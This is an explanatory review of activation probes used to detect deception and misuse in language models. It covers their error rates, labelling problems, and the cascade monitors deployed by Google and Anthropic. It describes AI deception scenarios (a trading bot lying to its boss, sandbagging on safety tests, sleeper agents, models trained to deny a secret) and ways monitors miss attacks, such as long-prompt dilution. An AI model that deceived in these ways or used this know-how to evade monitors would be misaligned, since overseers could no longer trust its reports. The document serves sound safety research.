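The second monitor is more ambitious because it was meant to detect deception in models not trained to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published it in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One training prompt begins "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". The same factual statement follows both prompts, and the researchers supply it rather than having the model write it. A linear probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. The researchers leave out the statement's last five tokens, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

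The tests were much richer than the training data. In one, the model acts as a trading bot that has traded on inside information and must report to its boss. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety test. The probe's AUROCs were above 0.96. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give the original detection rate as at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but they could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. After they corrected the mistake, the rate fell to 73.2%.

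The mistake was in the alarm threshold. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the average that only 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of tokens exceeded, pooled across all the replies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless replies are ten tokens long and score high, while the rest are 200 tokens long and score low. The short replies make up 2% of the replies but only 0.1% of the tokens. A threshold based on tokens could fall below their average scores, and 2% of harmless replies would then set off the alarm instead of the intended 1%.

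A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when the false-alarm rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports that a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

In that study, the experimenters fed records of agents running on Google's Gemini into a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed GLM's activations. The probe had no access to Gemini's intentions, so it must have used something in GLM's representation of the text. A probe applied to a model's own replies might also detect how the model represents the text rather than what it intends.

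### Lying, obeying or playing a part

Given its training data, the Apollo probe might detect deception, an instruction to lie, role-playing, deception as a topic, or the model's awareness of doing wrong. The insider-trading test doesn't separate these possibilities, because the model plays a character, the conversation is about a secret, company policy forbids the trade, and the final answer is a lie.

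Other researchers found early on that these probes also flag fiction and role-play, as did Natarajan and colleagues. They tested a probe trained on the original prompts on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies from Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, down to 0.374, on MASK, a test that gives a model a reason to lie about facts it knows. On MASK, the probe usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the prompt told the model to speak for an aircraft maker and play down its problems. The model truthfully answered a question about a software fault, but the probe flagged the answer.

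*The Truth Was Never Gone* explains how a related kind of probe could produce a score like 0.374 even if the model isn't hiding what it knows. If researchers train a truth probe only on tasks where the model should answer truthfully, the true answer is always the answer the task requires, so the probe may learn to detect the required answer instead of the true one. Such a probe would score below chance when the task requires a lie. The Apollo probe was trained on different data, but its result for the spokesperson fits this pattern.

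Natarajan and colleagues' results don't support their more favourable conclusion that probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a reply. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. The same statements follow both prompts, so the statements can't help a probe tell the two apart, whatever it detects. Only the wording of the prompts differs, so a probe that detected instructions would produce the same 70.6%. Wording also determined most of each direction in Noël's study of evaluation awareness.

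They have better evidence for doubting that one probe can catch every kind of deception. Choosing the best of their specialised probes for each data set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, although part of this gain comes from choosing and scoring the probes on the same data. Probes trained directly on each data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A probe can therefore separate honest from deceptive replies on nearly every data set, but the differences it detects seem to vary from one data set to the next.

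von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the rival meanings more directly. They gave three open models 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, whose beliefs conflict with the facts. For each question, they collected the model's false answer in the role and its true answer as an ordinary assistant. A probe can sort these answers just by noticing whether the prompt assigns a role. In a second version, they therefore placed both answers after the role prompt.

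They also built three tests in which the correct answer has another property that usually accompanies lying. In the first, examples that reward wrong answers make the correct answer unlikely. In the second, a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, so the correct answer contradicts that belief. In the third, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and a wrong answer is in square ones. The table gives AUROCs for rating true answers as more honest than false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

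| Source of the probe | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the role prompt | True answer is unlikely | True answer contradicts the character | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, stories with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Anthropic, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
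| Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues, new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the Apollo probe's score falls from 0.862 in the first column to 0.438 in the second. A probe that read only the prompt would do similarly, scoring well in the first column and 0.5 in the second, where the prompt is the same for both answers. But the prompt can't explain the 0.170, which shows that the probe also reacts to replies that break an instruction. The topic of deception can't explain it either, since the test is about arithmetic and brackets. Awareness of doing wrong fits better, if a model treats a formatting error as a small offence. No single label fits the whole row, so the probe's weights probably mix several properties, as the French probe's could.

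Some low scores in the table are not failures. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a role. They defend this on safety grounds, because a false statement can harm a reader whatever the reason for it. Someone looking for intentional deception could reply that an actor who says the earth is flat isn't deceiving anyone. The Anthropic probe's score of 0.549 is also unsurprising, because Llama is not a sleeper agent.

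The paper's own probe passed every test, but it had an advantage because its training data already separated truth from obedience and likelihood. It was trained on simple true and false statements and on questions that the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. Its score of 0.976 on the role prompts is more impressive, because it had not trained on roles. Still, a probe that passes the known tests may fail others. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly 1 on all three special tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the role prompt, so some unidentified factor must have affected its scores.

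### Models trained to keep a secret

All these lies were prompted, but a model that has learned to lie during training is a greater worry. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) included both kinds of lie in Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo method's balanced accuracy on this collection was often close to chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it labels as honest.

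Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubted whether the trained models in such tests were lying. A model trained to say the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just have learned to produce the words. So they trained 13 new models that write out their reasoning before answering, and kept only the responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. One of these models believes that its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the verb needs a feminine ending, but when asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does.

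Their version of the Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest replies, but the threshold they had set on ordinary chats no longer separated the two well. Their own "Did you lie?" probe did better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

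The Apollo probe was also near chance when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make the original models keep the secret about gender, so it could not reliably detect this kind of lie even before training. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the same prompted secret, which suggests that training weakened its signal. A judge that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

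### Why nobody can label deception with confidence

To score a detector, researchers need replies they know to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field has hardly any. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. To identify such deception, researchers must know what the system believed and wanted.

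Suppose an AI shopping assistant says that the cheaper kettle is out of stock when it isn't. The assistant may have misread the stock list, repeated a sales line from its training, played the pushy salesman described in its prompt, or wanted the customer to buy the more expensive kettle. Only the last case is strategic deception, but the assistant's words are the same in all four.

Smith and colleagues compare the habit to an opossum playing dead by instinct, and the strategy to a poker player bluffing because of what an opponent will conclude. One way to tell them apart is to change what the other party knows. If the assistant still says "out of stock" to a customer who has the stock list open, a habit is more likely. Smith and colleagues also ask which of the two Anthropic's sleeper agents show, since these models may carry out a conditioned response to "2024" without aiming to deceive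 anyone. A detector that works on habits might not work on strategies, because the two may have little in common inside the model.

Role-play is a second source of doubt. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility beneath the White House, and the president asks about a security breach there. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod-straight posture, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, though the question itself may have raised that suspicion.

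Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. A benchmark that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore penalise a detector for correctly classifying the statement as sincere.

Written reasoning can supply better labels when a model states its plan to deceive. But then every positive example contains an explicit plan, so a detector that only recognizes such plans will appear to detect deception. Cooney and colleagues describe a related circularity, in which researchers can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they first detect the lie by some other method. Benchmarks can therefore contain only lies that some method already catches, and these may be easier to detect than the rest.

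These doubts apply to bad results as well as good ones, because a probe that fails on a mislabelled benchmark may be more accurate than its score indicates.

### Can a detector do without a meaning?

These probes can be useful in practice because an alarm needs only a stable correlation. A smoke detector is useful even though it responds to particles in the air and not to fire itself. Cooney and colleagues call the corresponding position the weak hope, under which a lie detector is one auditing tool among many and helps even if it picks up general misbehaviour. A false alarm then takes up some of an investigator's time. Under the strong hope, a detector would support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal" with 95% confidence. They consider the weak hope plausible but the strong hope well out of reach.

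Some evidence suggests the correlation can be quite stable. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe built on Qwen also worked in two other model families, and that a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The second probe therefore can't be detecting only particular English words, but it could still be detecting something other than deception that accompanied the lies in every language.

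*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes in Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but were fragile when the style or subject changed. One explanation Kumar tests is that these probes track a kind of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rather than deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. If so, they can't be expected to flag harmful statements that the model represents as true.

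A probe's test score is a poor guide to how it will perform in new situations unless we know what the probe responds to. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies in tests where every lie was told on instruction. It should also catch about 95% of unprompted lies if it detects lying, but only about 1%, its false-alarm rate, if it detects the instruction. Testing it on ten unprompted lies would almost certainly show which it detects, whereas another 1,000 tests of the old kind would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

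Whether researchers need a known meaning therefore depends on whether they can collect examples of what they want to catch. Companies that monitor for misuse can write harmful requests themselves and test the probe on them. To test a probe for strategic deception, someone would first have to find the ten unprompted lies and show that they were lies. Smith and colleagues see the best prospects in agents that use tools to carry out tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If the shopping assistant reserves the last cheap kettle for another customer and then says there never was one, the reservation is evidence that it knew its statement was false.

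## Misuse probes in deployed assistants

Probes for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, avoid much of the labelling problem that affects deception probes, because developers can write the test cases themselves. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built misuse probes, which they judge by how much misuse the probes miss, how many harmless requests they flag and how much computing they need. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of the service because it uses activations that the assistant computes anyway, whereas checking every request with another language model might double that cost.

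### How Gemini's probe handles long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes use only the user's input, taking activations from a middle layer at every token. The training data included attack requests, ordinary prompts and harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

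A probe of this kind gives every token a score, but the monitor needs one score for the whole prompt. Earlier probes often took the average, which fails on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request takes up 200 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the average is 2, well above a threshold of 0. If the user puts the same request into a million tokens of computer code, the average falls to −0.999 and the probe misses it.

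An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but that may not be enough. Even if each harmful token has 400 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens make up only about 7% of the total weight in the long prompt, and the score is −0.56.

Using the highest token score prevents this dilution, but a single harmless token can then trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million does so, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

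The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests is a compromise. It moves a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average of the scores in each window and keeps the highest average:

score = maxₜ ( Σⱼ *α*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σⱼ *α*ⱼ ), with *j* from *t* − 9 to *t*,

where *s*ⱼ is a token's score and *α*ⱼ its weight. Neighbouring tokens can outweigh a stray one, while text outside the window can't dilute a harmful passage.

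The table shows how often each method flagged harmless prompts and how often it missed attacks. The last row gives the results for a language model that reads the prompt and classifies it.

| Method | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
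| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

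The paper says at one point that attention probes flag too many long prompts, but these results show the opposite. Training on long prompts also fixes the problem, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. The window design gets similar results when trained only on short prompts. It still misses about a quarter of attacks that develop over several turns, roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash misses.

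Kramár and colleagues ranked the methods by a combined error rate that gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of misses. The chosen probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Another variant had an error of 2.5%, higher than Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.2%), although the paper claims that this variant outperforms all the language models.

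AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, was also used to generate about 2,500 probe designs. One of them did about as well as the window design. Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention". A developer who cares only about error rates has no reason to reject such a probe.

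### Why most flags are wrong and the probe is still useful

When misuse is rare, most of a probe's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are misuse, and a probe catches 95% of misuse and flags 1% of harmless requests. It produces 95 true flags and about 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If a company suspended every user the probe flagged, nearly all of the suspended users would be innocent.

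A probe like this could have an AUROC above 0.99. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore separates the claim that a probe predicts accurately on stored data from the claim that it works as an alarm. It cites a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 that made results worse once its output triggered interventions.

The probe is still useful because it narrows the search. A slower and more accurate check now needs to run on only 10,094 requests, about 1% of the traffic. If that check also catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless requests among them, about 90 true flags and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half of the final flags are correct.

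This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both stages wrongly flag the same harmless security questions, many more false flags will remain. The second check also can't catch the five misuses the probe missed, so developers have a reason to set the probe's threshold low and accept more false flags at the first stage.

Kramár and colleagues built a system of this kind with two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a language model. When the language model judged 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the model alone. Another setting did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

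### Monitoring Claude's replies

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system's probe takes more input than Gemini's. It uses activations from every layer of Claude and monitors the reply as Claude writes it, because some exchanges look harmless until the answer begins.

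The probe must score every token, but each training label describes an entire exchange. The same harmless opening about chemistry might lead to a dangerous answer in one exchange and a safe one in another. Ordinary training would then push the probe's score for that harmless opening towards halfway between safe and harmful.

To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the training error at position *t* by

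*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions. If the opening scores −3 and the dangerous part scores 3, a position in the dangerous part counts about 400 times as much, because e⁶ is about 400. The probe can therefore call the opening harmless at almost no penalty. In a safe exchange, a single passage that the probe confidently calls harmful dominates the error, which teaches the probe to avoid false alarms. Once trained, the probe uses a running average instead, which requires it to store only one number between tokens.

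The probe needs very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, it uses about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model. It then adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, and refuses if the total is too high. The probe's score still counts at this stage because the probe and the classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did. This is some evidence that the two stages make different mistakes, an assumption required for the base-rate calculation.

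The probe was tested on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information out of a model. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of these attempts, which is the closest figure to a miss rate. In adversarial testing, both companies found that people could still get some harmful requests past their monitors.

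Anthropic ran the full system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without affecting the replies users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. So about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have been refused, which is close to the share of correct flags in the invented example. The false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, because the refusals include every false alarm and nearly all traffic is harmless. It may be lower, because some of the refusals may have been for real misuse.

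Cunningham and colleagues compare this figure with the 0.38% published for an earlier system. In their own comparison, the figure was 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate designs without a probe. Adding the probe cut computation to an eighth of what the less compute-intensive intermediate design used, but refusals rose slightly.

The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so it may respond partly to scientific subject matter. This matters little when a second stage checks the flagged requests. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first stage of OpenAI's system only determines whether a text is about biology, not whether it is harmful.

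Anthropic now uses a similar design against cyberattacks. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, a probe screens all traffic to Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and escalates flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says its cyber safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 users may look for vulnerabilities in source code.

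According to a company statement quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 requests flagged for cyber or biological risk go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user can see the switch. A user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic has also given Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. This catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

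### Would an SAE make a better detector?

A company could build its detector from SAE features instead of raw activations, and the features' labels might then show what triggers an alarm. Because an SAE computes its features from the activations, it can't add information about the request, and it may lose some. But it can help a probe learn if it puts the relevant information in a simpler form, especially when training examples are few or unlike real traffic.

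*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Averaged over the data sets, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, in all four conditions. Simpler methods were also about as good as SAEs at finding misleading correlations and faulty data, tasks for which SAEs had at first seemed useful. Two of the researchers write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted SAEs to win, but apparent gains kept disappearing once they found a stronger method to compare with.

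Google DeepMind's comparison was closer to misuse monitoring. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts unlike those used for training. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

Missing features may be one reason. In a test on artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. If the dictionary has no feature for the property a monitor needs to detect, the probe has to combine other features to detect it.

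The clearest later result in favour of SAEs comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Privacy rules required Goodfire to train on synthetic messages. On real messages in English and Japanese, SAE probes found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed them.

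The probes read Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main assistant. They reached an F1 score (which penalizes both missed items and false alarms) of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked the same model to find the data. Larger language models with similar performance cost 10 to 500 times as much as the probes.

This result shows that SAE probes can have an advantage when the training data differ greatly from real traffic, but it doesn't overturn the earlier results. The task was to label individual tokens rather than whole prompts, and the SAE probes had no advantage on English data alone. A smaller model fine-tuned for the task matched them when detections had to mark the exact words and beat them when partial matches counted. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a set of notes on a podcast with two Goodfire staff, lists personal data among the tasks on which SAE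 features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

Goodfire says the features its probe used were easy to interpret, but it did not publish the analysis behind this claim. In the comparisons on harmful intent and under difficult conditions, the detector expected to give better explanations was no more accurate than the other.

### The pragmatic case and its limits

Results like these helped change how some researchers choose their methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains why their team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They propose measuring progress on tasks that stand in for real safety problems. They also propose starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and developing more complicated ones only if those fail.

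Misuse monitoring is a good case for using probes before knowing what they represent. The task matters, developers can measure success, and waiting would have left them without a monitor that takes little compute.

Joshi and colleagues reply to this view by arguing that success on a test may not carry over to real use. Gemini's early probes fit that argument. The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, so someone who tested it only on short attacks would have had no warning of the higher failure rate. Kramár and colleagues did not need to learn what the probe represented to fix this. They tested long prompts because they knew that users send them, and then changed how the probe pooled its scores. When developers can foresee a new condition and collect examples of it, further testing is usually quicker than identifying the feature.

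Testing helps less with conditions that nobody foresees or traffic that the monitor never receives. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Measuring the classifiers' error rate on other traffic would not have revealed this gap, and neither would knowing exactly what they detect.

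Other critics worry about the approach's effect on research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that if interpretability has to beat cheaper methods on a metric, work will survive because it scored well rather than because it produced understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their discoveries would be useful. These are reasons to fund some research without an immediate test, but not for a company to deploy a less accurate monitor because its features have labels.

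### Which uses need a known meaning

A company can use a probe to select requests for a second check without knowing what the probe represents. It does need error rates measured on the current version of the assistant and on recent traffic of the same kind, and a second check that can correct the probe's mistakes. The same applies to sending flagged requests to a weaker model, provided the company can accept that some harmless requests will be sent there too.

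A company that uses a misuse probe may not be able to tell a user why it flagged her question. Suppose a student asks how the Equifax breach worked and the probe flags her question. The company can tell her that an automated check flagged it and how often that check is wrong. It can't truthfully say that the probe flagged her question because she was seeking help with an attack, since the probe may have responded to the name of a software vulnerability or to security vocabulary in general. A second classifier run on her text could produce a reason for upholding the flag, but that reason wouldn't explain what set off the probe.

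A flag also cannot show that a user has bad intentions. Anthropic notes that a request for help breaking into a network may come from a professional with permission to test it, and that its legitimacy depends on who is asking and with what authority. If a professional and a criminal send identical text, the model computes identical activations, so no probe on those activations can tell them apart. According to NeuralTrust, Anthropic therefore lets vetted professionals apply to have some blocks lifted.

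Knowing what a probe detects matters most when someone wants to certify a model's motives. A probe that rarely misses requests for malware provides no evidence about what the assistant itself is trying to do. A probe for hidden aims could provide such evidence, but confirmed examples are scarce, as they are for deception probes, so developers would need other evidence that it responds to the model's aims. *Telling FIBS* (2026) recommends probes for monitoring risky models in use, but says that ambitious audits before release still have to wait for a better understanding of the personas that models adopt. Nanda is more pessimistic. In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he sees no realistic way for researchers to understand models well enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want".
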